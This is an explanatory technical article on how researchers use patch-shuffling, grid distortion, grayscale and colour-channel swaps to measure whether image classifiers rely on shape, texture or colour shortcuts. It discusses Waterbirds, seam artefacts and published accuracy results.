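# Removing shape or colour from images to expose texture and colour shortcuts in image classifiers

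## Shape, texture and colour as cues, and when a cue is a shortcut

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "teapot". It learns from a large set of pictures that people have labelled, but it may not learn the features a person would use. For example, a classifier may label cows correctly because the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, and then fail on a cow at the beach. To test for such shortcuts, researchers alter images and measure how well a classifier can still label them. They cut a photograph into squares and shuffle them to break up the shape of whatever it shows, or turn it grey to remove the colour. The altered images can also help train another classifier to rely less on the unwanted feature.

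Most image classifiers belong to one of two families of neural network. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever it occurs, and later layers combine the responses over larger and larger areas. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information through many layers. In a common design, an extra token, called the CLS token, collects information from all the patches, and the network uses that token to classify the image.

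Both families usually learn by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or ordinary training. Given *n* labelled images $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $\ell$ that is large when a network with parameters $\theta$ gives the right label a low probability, ERM looks for

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Training a classifier means lowering its average error on the training images, and the formula for that error doesn't take into account why an answer is right.

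### The three cues

A cue is a kind of visual information that can help identify what an image shows. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cues: shape, texture and colour. Shape is the information in contours and in the arrangement of parts. Texture is repeating pattern and fine surface detail. Colour is chromatic information, regardless of where it appears in the image. The paper also distinguishes global shape, which is the outline and layout of the whole object, from local shape, which is the form of its parts.

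An iPod and a comic book show why global shape and local structure need separate names. Both are rectangles with nearly the same global shape, so we tell them apart by their local structure. The example comes from *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which also gives a test for texture. A honeycomb passes because it stays recognisable when someone cuts the picture into small pieces of various sizes, while an hourglass does not.

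The boundaries between these cues are blurred. A single feather has its own shape, but the feathers on a wing form a surface pattern when seen from a distance. Burgert and colleagues concede that the cues are continuous and depend on one another, so no transformation completely removes one and leaves the others intact.

### When a cue becomes a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the general account of how classifiers go wrong in this way. Their simplest demonstration is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same sort. When the positions changed, it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and had ignored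 their shape. (A CNN could not have taken this particular route, since its filters work the same way everywhere in the picture.)

At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, as the moons were smaller than the stars. Finding out which rule a classifier learned requires test pictures that differ systematically from the training set, because all three rules also fit any number of new pictures from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though few people would hesitate to choose shape for stars and moons. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still starts from this definition, and lists context and texture as the usual forms in vision.

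Real cases can be harder to spot. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

### The Waterbirds dataset

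Much of the work on correcting shortcuts uses one artificial dataset in which the shortcut is known in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

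A rule based only on the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every waterbird in a forest. A ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images weighted to match the training mix, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The background rule would have scored zero on that combination, so the network had evidently learned something about the birds too. It had also fitted the training images perfectly, including the 5% that the background rule would get wrong, so the weakness only showed on new images.

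*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) uses a second version of the dataset alongside the original. This version has equal numbers of the two kinds of bird. The background matches the bird in 90% of training images, and the relation is reversed in the test set, so a classifier that used only the background would be 90% accurate in training but 10% accurate on the test set. Accuracies on this version and the original are therefore not comparable.

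Puli and colleagues also supply the vocabulary. A semantic feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same in every setting of the task, and a nuisance is one whose relation to the label changes between settings. In Waterbirds the shape of the wings and the webbed feet are semantic, and the background is a nuisance. Write $y$ for the label, $x^*$ for the semantic features, $z$ for the nuisance, $x$ for the image and $D$ for the setting. Their assumption is that every setting follows the same recipe,

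$$p_D(y, z, x^*, x) = p(y, x^*)\; p_D(z \mid y)\; p(x \mid z, x^*),$$

and only the middle factor carries the subscript $D$. Birds keep their feet from one setting to the next. What changes is how often a waterbird comes with water behind it.

Puli and colleagues prove that an algorithm cannot, in general, work out from training data alone which features are shortcuts. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of settings in which one predictor reaches 90% accuracy everywhere, but the algorithm, trained on data from one setting, does no better than chance in some other. The proof builds two families that call for opposite rules but share one setting with identical images and labels. An algorithm trained on that setting cannot determine which family it is in. Somebody has to supply outside knowledge, for example by choosing which cue to destroy.

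No cue is inherently a shortcut. Stripes and grass are both textures, but stripes are a reasonable way to tell a zebra from a horse because zebras have them in any setting, while grass is a poor way to recognise a cow because cows also appear elsewhere. A cue's usefulness also depends on which classes must be told apart. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* that shape is needed to distinguish a zebra from a car painted like one. In one of their vehicle datasets, the military vehicles are always green, so colour is an excellent cue within that dataset but could mislead a classifier shown a sand-coloured tank.

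### Training a new model on damaged images

Researchers use altered images in three different experiments, and their results are easy to confuse. In one, they shuffle the patches of every training and test image and train a new network on the shuffled images. If the network reaches high accuracy on the test set, the shuffled images must still contain information about the label. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the same procedure for language data, which is to reduce every example to one part of the input, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the reduced test set. This procedure measures a property of the data. The accuracy attainable after retraining generally rises with the mutual information between the altered image and its class, which is how much the image reveals about the class (*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*,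 2023).

To isolate texture, Ge and colleagues turned each object grey, picked four random patches from inside it and joined them into a new image. On twelve classes chosen because shape seemed to define them, a small CNN trained on these images reached 84%, against 90% for one trained on shape alone. This suggests that the texture of these objects carries much of the information needed to classify them. But it does not show that a network trained on intact pictures uses texture, since that network might reach the same labels through shape. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction for text, where success on partial input proves that a cue exists but not that a model given the full input uses it. So a high score after training on shuffled images cannot settle the old claim that CNNs prefer texture.

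Low accuracy after retraining on shuffled images does not rule out a shortcut either. Feng and colleagues built a dataset of sentence pairs with a code word in each sentence, where only the two words together determined the label. A model given one sentence could do no better than chance, but a model given both could label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence. An image shortcut could similarly be spread over several patches, such as the layout of a scene. Shuffling would destroy it along with the object's shape, so the retrained network's accuracy would not reveal it.

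### Testing a finished model on damaged images

Finding out what a particular network relies on requires testing that network. The procedure is to train it on intact images and then, without retraining it, test it on damaged ones. Burgert and colleagues measure a network's reliance on a cue by how much accuracy drops when they suppress that cue.

Removing information from a picture also makes it unfamiliar to the network, which can itself lower accuracy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. A ResNet-50 trained on intact pictures scored 76.68% on clean images but 0.5% on the damaged ones. Another ResNet-50, trained from scratch on the damaged pictures, reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, but the first network could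 not use it in that form. A drop in accuracy on shuffled images may likewise come partly from the new edges between patches and not only from the lost shape.

A good control keeps the edited images equally unfamiliar to the network. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted each object onto the background of another picture. The new background came from the same class in one test set and from a random class in the other. Both sets contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects the background. This difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on the full ImageNet and 13 to 22 for networks trained on only the nine classes.

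The same authors also measured accuracy on backgrounds alone, with the object removed. Random guessing would give 11%.

| What the networks were trained on | Accuracy on backgrounds alone |
|---|---|
| Backgrounds alone | about 40–50% |
| Intact pictures, nine classes | 42–46% |
| Intact pictures, full ImageNet | 12–21% |
| Objects pasted on random backgrounds, nine classes | 15% |

The top row shows that the backgrounds hold a strong signal. The rows below it show that networks differ greatly in how much they use this signal, which can't be inferred from the top row alone. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons why training on the full ImageNet weakens dependence on backgrounds, the larger number of images and the finer classes, and found support for neither.

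Newer networks still rely on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to wholly unrelated. Accuracy fell as the mismatch grew in all 35 models, which included CNNs, ViTs and models trained on images with text. The drop from one end of the range to the other was roughly 9 to 19 percentage points. When the object was removed, six representative models still predicted its class 13.3% of the time, out of a thousand possible classes. For some of the errors in one ViT, many patch tokens still pointed to the right object although the final answer was wrong, so a network that depends on the background can still detect the object.

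A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading. If two cues each suffice for the right answer, removing one may not lower accuracy, even though the network uses both. Some networks have also been trained on images altered in similar ways. Burgert and colleagues warn that Cutout, a training technique that blanks out part of a picture, resembles patch-shuffling closely enough to affect the results of pretrained models.

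### Training a biased model to correct another

Puli and colleagues train on damaged images to get a biased model that predicts the label from nuisances alone. They then use its predictions to steer a second model away from those nuisances. In Waterbirds, they shuffle small patches of each training picture. This breaks up the birds' wings and feet but leaves water recognisable, so a network trained on the shuffled pictures has to rely largely on the background. The pictures it gets wrong are mostly exceptions, such as gulls in a forest. The second model is trained on intact pictures and can give more weight to the ones the first model got wrong.

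A semantic corruption damages an image so that, once the nuisance is known, the damaged image contains no further information about the semantic features. Any better-than-chance prediction from it must then come from nuisances. The damage can be too heavy or too light. Replacing every pixel with random noise removes all the semantic features, but it also removes the background, so the biased model has nothing left to learn. Damage that is too light leaves some semantic features intact, such as part of a bird, and the second model then learns to discount valid evidence.

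A high score for the biased model therefore does not prove that it is biased in the intended way. A shuffled image of a gull still shows its white plumage, which may be as informative about the bird as the sea is about the background. Puli and colleagues note that without labels for the nuisance, one cannot measure how far a model trained on damaged images is from one trained on the nuisance itself. The evidence has to come from testing the second model on data where the relation between bird and background has changed. On Waterbirds, the second model did beat ordinary training in this test, which supports the method as a correction but does not measure how much an ordinary network relies on any one cue.

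## Patch-shuffling: what it destroys and what it leaves

Patch-shuffling cuts an image into a grid of equal square patches and rearranges them at random within the grid, without rotating them or changing their pixels. The grid size $g$ is the number of patches along one side, and the patch size $p$ is the width of one patch in pixels. If $P_1, \dots, P_{g^2}$ are the patches in reading order and $\pi$ is a random permutation of the numbers from 1 to $g^2$, position $i$ of the new image holds patch $P_{\pi(i)}$.

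Researchers were testing CNNs on patch-shuffled images by 2019. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes patch-shuffling as a way to break up shape and edges while keeping local texture, provided the grid is not too fine. *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019) used grid sizes of 2, 4 and 8. *The Shape of Events* (2026) still uses the test and gives the same reason for it.

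### One order for all images, or a new order for each

A program can shuffle the patches of every image into the same order or draw a new order for each image. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) defines both options for single pixels, equivalent to a patch size of 1. Using the same order for every image loses no information, since anyone who knew the order could put the pixels back, but it can still make learning harder. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, applied one fixed pixel order to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. A fully connected network, which gives every pixel its own weights and has no built-in information about which pixels are adjacent, reached 59.3% accuracy with or without the shuffle. A CNN fell from 88.9% to 57.3%, because the shuffle scattered the local patterns that its filters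 detect.

Drawing a new order for each image destroys information, because a given position no longer holds the same part of the picture from one image to the next. In *Position* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained to classify handwritten digits had an error rate of about 2% on intact test images, 4–6% with one shared pixel order, and 44–46% with a new order for each image. A new order for each image preserves only the number of pixels of each brightness. The order therefore has to vary between images to remove shape, and Puli and colleagues draw it at random, independently of the image.

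### The arithmetic of the grid

Puli and colleagues used images 224 pixels wide and tried patch sizes of 7, 14, 28 and 56 pixels, which all divide 224 exactly. For Waterbirds they chose 14 pixels, which gives 16 patches along each side and 256 in all.

Burgert and colleagues choose a grid size instead. A grid size of 3 gives 9 patches, and 6 gives 36. Neither 3 nor 6 divides 224 evenly, so equal patches of whole pixels cannot exactly cover a 224-pixel image. The code for *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026), which cuts up 28-pixel images of digits, rounds the patch width down and discards the leftover pixels at the right and bottom. For a 224-pixel image, the same rule would give patches 74 or 37 pixels wide and lose two rows and two columns of pixels.

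Some patches that were neighbours in the original will end up side by side again by chance. To find how often, take any two side-by-side positions in the shuffled image. Every ordered pair of different patches is equally likely to fill them, and there are $g^2(g^2-1)$ such pairs. Only $g(g-1)$ of them were side by side, in that order, in the original. The probability that the two positions hold true neighbours is therefore

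$$\frac{g(g-1)}{g^2(g^2-1)} = \frac{1}{g(g+1)},$$

which is 1/12 for $g = 3$ and 1/42 for $g = 6$. The same holds for positions one above the other. A grid has $2g(g-1)$ joins between patches, so on average $2(g-1)/(g+1)$ of them survive. That is 1 join out of 12 for a grid size of 3 and about 1.4 out of 60 for a grid size of 6. However fine the grid, the average never reaches 2. Even a coarse shuffle thus breaks nearly every join, and the main effect of a finer grid is to make the pieces smaller.

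### Patch size as the boundary between shape and texture

Shuffling leaves the contents of each patch unchanged and also preserves some properties of the whole image. *Jigsaw3D* (2025) proves that the mean and variance of each colour channel stay the same, because shuffling only moves pixels. For the same reason, the full distribution of colours stays the same, so a colour tint survives a shuffle at any grid size.

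A part of an object, such as an eye, survives if it is smaller than a patch and no cut passes through it. For a square part $w$ pixels wide, at a random place in the image, the probability of escaping every cut is

$$\left(\frac{g(p-w+1)}{gp-w+1}\right)^2$$

as long as $w$ is no larger than $p$, and zero otherwise. The table applies this to a 224-pixel image, with patch widths rounded down.

| Grid size | Patches | Patch width | Two side-by-side positions hold true neighbours | 10-pixel part stays whole | 40-pixel part stays whole |
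|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 74 pixels | 1/12 | 84% | 33% |
| 6 | 36 | 37 pixels | 1/42 | 62% | 0% |
| 16 | 256 | 14 pixels | 1/272 | 14% | 0% |

Shuffling breaks up features that span several patches and preserves those that fit inside one, so the patch size decides what the experiment treats as shape and what it treats as texture. Burgert and colleagues use a grid size of 3 to suppress global shape and 6 to suppress local shape as well. But at a grid size of 6, a 10-pixel eye has a 62% chance of staying whole. An eye is not texture in the sense of a repeating surface pattern, so a network that does well on these images may be recognising small shapes.

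How much patch-shuffling destroys also depends on the object's size in the frame. A bird that fills the picture is cut into dozens of pieces, while a distant bird 30 pixels wide may land in a single patch with its outline complete. Puli and colleagues note that using the method to train a biased model requires semantic features larger than a patch and nuisances smaller than one. When that holds, a random permutation can remove the semantic features entirely, as they prove for a simple artificial example.

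The same grid size produces different patch sizes on images of different resolution. A grid size of 8 gives 28-pixel patches on a 224-pixel image but 8-pixel patches on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-pixel images. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, all the networks scored about the same on Tiny ImageNet at this grid size, which the paper attributes to severe loss of information. For some tasks, however, 8-pixel patches retain enough information for accurate classification. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers to identify which image generator had made a picture. Their accuracy was 99.43% on pictures shuffled in 32-pixel patches and 92.49% with 8-pixel patches.

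### Checking the loss of shape and the survival of texture

Burgert and colleagues checked their transformations on 800 ImageNet images, without using a classifier. They compared a grey version of each image, $x$, with its damaged version, $\hat{x}$, on four measures. Two concern texture:

- Local variance (LV) is the variance of brightness within windows of 11 × 11 pixels, averaged over the image. The score is the damaged image's value divided by the original's, with a maximum of 1.
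- High-frequency energy (HFE) comes from the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. It is the share of the total energy that lies in the finer waves. The score is again a ratio with a maximum of 1.

The other two concern shape:

- Edge structural similarity (ESSIM) starts from a map of how strong the edge is at each pixel. It then compares the two maps, place by place, with a standard index of image similarity.
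- Gradient correlation (GC) compares how brightness changes from pixel to pixel. With $\partial_h$ for horizontal and $\partial_v$ for vertical change, it is

$$\mathrm{GC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{corr}(\partial_h x, \partial_h \hat{x}) + \mathrm{corr}(\partial_v x, \partial_v \hat{x})\right].$$

The texture score is the average of LV and HFE, and the shape score is the average of ESSIM and GC. An undamaged image scores 1 on both. After shuffling at a grid size of 6, the texture score was 1.000 and the shape score 0.176, from an ESSIM of 0.205 and a GC of 0.147. (The main text calls the averages harmonic, but 0.176 is the arithmetic mean, which is also what the appendix defines.)

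These scores support the method less firmly than they seem. LV and HFE cannot exceed 1, so they don't measure any fine detail that the shuffle adds. A texture score of 1.000 means that the shuffled images have at least as much fine variation as the originals, and they may well have more, because the cuts create new edges.

The shape score has a more serious weakness. ESSIM and GC both compare the same position in the two images, so they drop whenever an edge moves, even if the shape it belongs to is intact. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that both fall sharply when an image is moved five pixels to the side, although anyone can still see what it shows. Moving a patch that contains a complete small bird would also lower the score. The 0.176 therefore confirms that most edges have moved, but it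 does not measure how much recognisable shape is left inside the patches.

### Seams and other artefacts

Shuffling also adds straight false edges to the image, because brightness or colour usually changes suddenly where two unrelated patches meet. About 9% of pixels touch one of these seams at a grid size of 6, and 25% do with 14-pixel patches. Jiang and colleagues point out that shuffling also mixes the object with its background, so a piece of lawn may end up between two pieces of a dog.

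Studies that test networks on shuffled images usually attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the loss of shape. For example, *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam et al., 2021) takes lower accuracy on shuffled images as a sign that a network depends more on shape. *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, 2022) argues that this is a mistake, because the seams between patches can also cause errors.

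As evidence, they trained five copies of a small CNN on CIFAR-10, shuffled the test images on a 4 × 4 grid and recorded which wrong answers became more common. In all five copies, the new errors were concentrated on "truck", whereas one might expect them to spread over several classes if the networks merely lacked information. Trucks and shuffled images both have strong horizontal and vertical edges.

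Marcu and Prügel-Bennett measure this effect with a data interference index. For each trained copy $r$, let $c^r$ be the increase in how often class $c$ appears as a wrong answer, ignoring decreases and scaling by the number of classes. Let $c^r_{\max}$ be the increase for the class that gains most on average across the copies. The index is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\frac{c^r_{\max}}{\sum_c c^r}\; \mathbb{E}_{r'}\left[c^{r'}_{\max}\right]\right].$$

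This measure is high when errors increase sharply and a single class attracts most of the new ones. For networks with ordinary training, it was 2.82 on shuffled CIFAR-10 images, against 0.09 when the damage was random noise. On shuffled images it was 0.31 for networks trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another, so their training images already contained straight artificial edges.

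To check whether the networks with a high index were also the ones that relied most on shape, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett measured shape preference separately with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. On Tiny ImageNet, ordinarily trained networks chose the shape's label 10.6% of the time and CutMix networks 10.5%. On shuffled images, the ordinary networks were 13.5% accurate and the CutMix networks 42.3%. The shuffling test would therefore make the ordinary networks look far more dependent on shape, although the cue-conflict test found almost no difference.

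CutMix may have made the network less confused by seams, but it also teaches a network to recognise objects from fragments, which may help it use the parts that survive a shuffle. Under either explanation, accuracy on shuffled images reflects more than reliance on shape. Results also vary between studies. Training on pictures repainted in the style of paintings, which is meant to push networks towards shape, lowered accuracy on shuffled images in the experiments by Mummadi and colleagues, but in *The Shape of Events* a network with such training did about as well on them as an ordinary one.

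Burgert and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of the seams from that of the shuffling. They shuffled an image, copied a strip two pixels wide along every patch boundary, and laid these strips over the intact original. The result has the seams of a shuffled image, but every patch is in its original place. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each network kept at a grid size of 8. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN.

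| Network | Seams only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

The full shuffle did more damage than the seams alone in every case, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that seams do not explain the whole drop. Seams can still account for much of it, but their share varies between networks. The ResNet-50 with modern training lost 66 percentage points under the full shuffle and 45 from the seams alone, while ConvNeXtV2 lost 65 and only 9. These two networks score almost the same on shuffled images, apparently for different reasons. The control may somewhat overstate the effect of seams, since its strips also interrupt real contours.

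Seams between patches do less harm when a network is trained on shuffled images, as in the biased models of Puli and colleagues. Every training image then has seams, whatever its label, so they do not help the network predict the class.

### Other ways to break up an image

Patch rotation uses the same grid but turns each patch in place. The contours still break at the patch boundaries, but the rough layout remains, for example with sky at the top and grass at the bottom.

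Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with grid distortion. This method lays a grid of control points over the image, moves the points by random amounts up to a set limit, and stretches the picture smoothly between them. Because it doesn't cut the image, it leaves no seams, and neighbouring parts of the object stay connected.

The four measures allow a rough comparison. The grid distortion scores come from Jiang and colleagues, and the rest come from Burgert and colleagues. Both groups also scored the same Gaussian blur, which smooths away fine detail, and got similar results.

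| Transformation | LV | HFE | ESSIM | GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-shuffling, grid size 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |
| Patch rotation, grid size 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 |
| Grid distortion | 0.811 | 0.817 | 0.223 | 0.015 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |

Grid distortion avoids seams but loses some texture, because stretching smooths fine detail. Its gradient correlation of 0.015 is not reliable evidence that almost all shape is lost. Distortion moves nearly every edge, so, as with the five-pixel shift, the correlation would drop sharply even if the object were still easy to recognise.

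Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, changed the shape of the patches. Diamond shuffling rotates the grid by 45 degrees and wraps it around the image borders. Voronoi shuffling scatters 32 random points over the image and assigns every pixel to its nearest point, which divides the image into irregular cells with straight sides. It then fills each cell with a piece of the same shape from a random place in the original, so some parts of the image can appear twice and others not at all.

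On a 16-class subset of ImageNet, 43 classifiers averaged 69% accuracy when the images were shuffled in an 8 × 8 grid of squares, 34% with diamonds of similar size and 85% with Voronoi cells. Each diamond holds about as much of the picture as each square, so the gap between them suggests that the shape of the pieces has a large effect of its own. The higher accuracy with Voronoi cells is harder to interpret, because they are on average twice as large as the squares.

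Heinert and colleagues also warn that square shuffling may be less meaningful for ViTs, which earlier work had found to be resilient to it. One possible reason is that the cuts can line up with the ViT's patches. If those patches are 16 pixels wide, shuffling 32-pixel squares moves them without cutting through any, whereas a CNN's filters run across every seam between the squares.

Shuffling pixels across the whole image destroys both shape and texture and leaves only the distribution of colours. Shuffling them within each grid cell does roughly the reverse of patch-shuffling. *Source Identification* (2023) describes a version that randomly reorders the rows and columns of pixels in selected cells, which scrambles fine detail but keeps the overall structure of the image. Ivan tried a related method, swapping each pixel with a random one within a set distance. As that distance grew, the accuracy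 of CNNs trained on the images quickly fell to the level seen with a full pixel shuffle.

Another approach leaves the image intact and limits the network. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, introduced BagNets, networks that classify an image from small windows without using their arrangement. They replaced most of the 3 × 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters, which limits each window to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version. The network turns each window into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier converts these into evidence for every class. The network then averages this evidence over all windows. The average does not depend on where the windows are, so an image of five separate wheels would give stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

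A BagNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 87.6% of ImageNet images with 33-pixel windows and 80.5% with 17-pixel windows. Small windows therefore contain enough information to classify most of these images. Like retraining on shuffled images, this result doesn't show how an ordinary network classifies them. But BagNets avoid two faults of shuffling. Their windows contain no seams, and because the windows overlap, a small part that one window cuts in two can appear whole in the next.

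A BagNet with 33-pixel windows cannot use global shape, so losing global shape could not explain a drop in its accuracy after shuffling. Seams might explain it, because at a grid size of 6 only about one in forty of its windows would fit inside a single 37-pixel patch, and the rest would contain a seam. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett did find a high data interference index for BagNets with ordinary training.

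Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets draw much of their evidence from small shapes as well as texture, such as the beak of a flamingo or the eyes and legs of other animals. Some of the evidence came from outside the object. The networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for the camera. Cues this small can also survive patch-shuffling.

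## Grayscale and other changes to colour

Patch-shuffling leaves every pixel's colour unchanged, so it cannot show how much a classifier depends on colour. The simplest test for that is to convert the image to grayscale. A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255, for red (R), green (G) and blue (B). The usual conversion replaces them with a weighted sum,

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.$$

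These weights come from the television standard ITU-R 601. Green has the largest weight because the eye is most sensitive to it. The weights add up to 1, so a pixel that is already grey keeps its value. Most classifiers expect three channels, so the program copies *Y* into all three.

| Colour | (R, G, B) | Calculation | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red | (255, 0, 0) | 0.299 × 255 | 76 |
| Dark green | (0, 130, 0) | 0.587 × 130 | 76 |
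| Yellow | (255, 255, 0) | 0.886 × 255 | 226 |
| Blue | (0, 0, 255) | 0.114 × 255 | 29 |

Grayscale turns red and a certain dark green into the same grey. A red berry in front of a leaf of exactly that green would lose its outline, so grayscale can occasionally remove shape as well as colour. Yellow and blue remain distinct because yellow becomes a light grey and blue a dark one.

Other grayscale conversions map other colours to the same grey. *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues, 2024) obtains grey values by averaging the three channels or taking the largest. Averaging separates pure red (85) from the dark green (43), but gives pure blue the same value as red. Taking the largest channel turns pure red, yellow and blue all into 255.

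### What a grey image still reveals about colour

Grayscale removes hue (whether something is red or blue) and saturation (how vivid it is), but it keeps differences in brightness between classes. A classifier could still tell lemons from blueberries because lemons are lighter. Histogram equalisation reduces this problem by remapping each image's grey values so that they spread roughly evenly from black to white. Images then have similar overall brightness, although the lighter parts of each image remain lighter than the rest.

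In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) measured how well a network's internal representation of a grey image predicts the object's usual colour. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, each usually one of ten colours, and passed them through pretrained networks. They trained a linear classifier to predict the usual colour from the networks' internal values, and tested it on kinds of object not in its training data. For DINOv2-B, a widely used ViT, accuracy was 77.0% with colour images, 48.6% with grey ones and 43.8% with grey, equalised ones. Always guessing the most common colour would give 14.0%.

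Equalising overall brightness lowered accuracy by only about five points, so brightness explains little of how well a network can still predict colour from grayscale images. Most of the rest seems to come from recognising the object, or at least its general type. Chen and colleagues checked this by recolouring photographs, for example making a strawberry blue, and then turning them grey. The network could still predict the strawberry's usual colour, but not the blue it had been given. Converting an image to grayscale therefore removes its colour but not what a network has learned about the usual colours of objects.

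### Swapping channels and rotating hue

Another kind of test gives the object the wrong colour. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, did this by reordering the channels so that a pixel (R, G, B) becomes (G, B, R). Red (255, 0, 0) turns into blue (0, 0, 255), and yellow turns into magenta. Greys don't change, and the contours and surface patterns stay where they were. The swap is equivalent to rotating every hue by 240 degrees around the colour wheel. Other studies use a range of angles.

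To suppress colour, Burgert and colleagues also reorder the channels at random, which they describe as leaving intensity unaltered. Reordering preserves the plain average of the three channels but can change the weighted brightness *Y*. When red becomes blue, *Y* falls from 76 to 29, and when blue becomes green, it rises from 29 to 150. A network that fails on these images may therefore be reacting partly to the change in brightness.

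Swapping the colour channels the same way in every image loses no information, so a network trained from scratch on such images could learn the new colours as easily as the old ones. Channel swapping is therefore mainly useful for testing networks that are already trained. It shows how much misleading colour increases a network's errors, whereas grayscale shows the effect of missing colour.

### How much CNNs depend on colour

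Singh and colleagues argued that the debate about CNNs, then mostly about shape and texture, had neglected colour. They trained ResNet-18, a small CNN, on six datasets in their original colours, then tested it on original, grey and channel-swapped images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for networks trained from scratch and then for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classes | From scratch: original | Grey | Swapped | Pretrained: original | Grey | Swapped |
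|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects and animals) | 10 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 73.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 88.5 | 72.1 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 61.4 | 34.1 | 31.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 40.9 | 19.4 | 15.5 | 47.5 | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 |

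(The paper's appendix labels most of its Tiny ImageNet rows STL-10.)

Accuracy was always highest with the original colours and lowest with swapped colours, but the size of the drop varied by dataset. On grayscale images, the network trained from scratch lost 6 points on STL-10 and 75 on flowers. Three other CNNs, including a BagNet with 9-pixel windows, showed a similar pattern, and Singh and colleagues concluded that reliance on colour depends more on the dataset than on the architecture. They suggested that the number of classes might matter, since the two least affected datasets have the fewest. The kind of class probably matters too. Ge and colleagues, using a different method, also found that colour was the most important cue in CUB-200, where many species have similar outlines.

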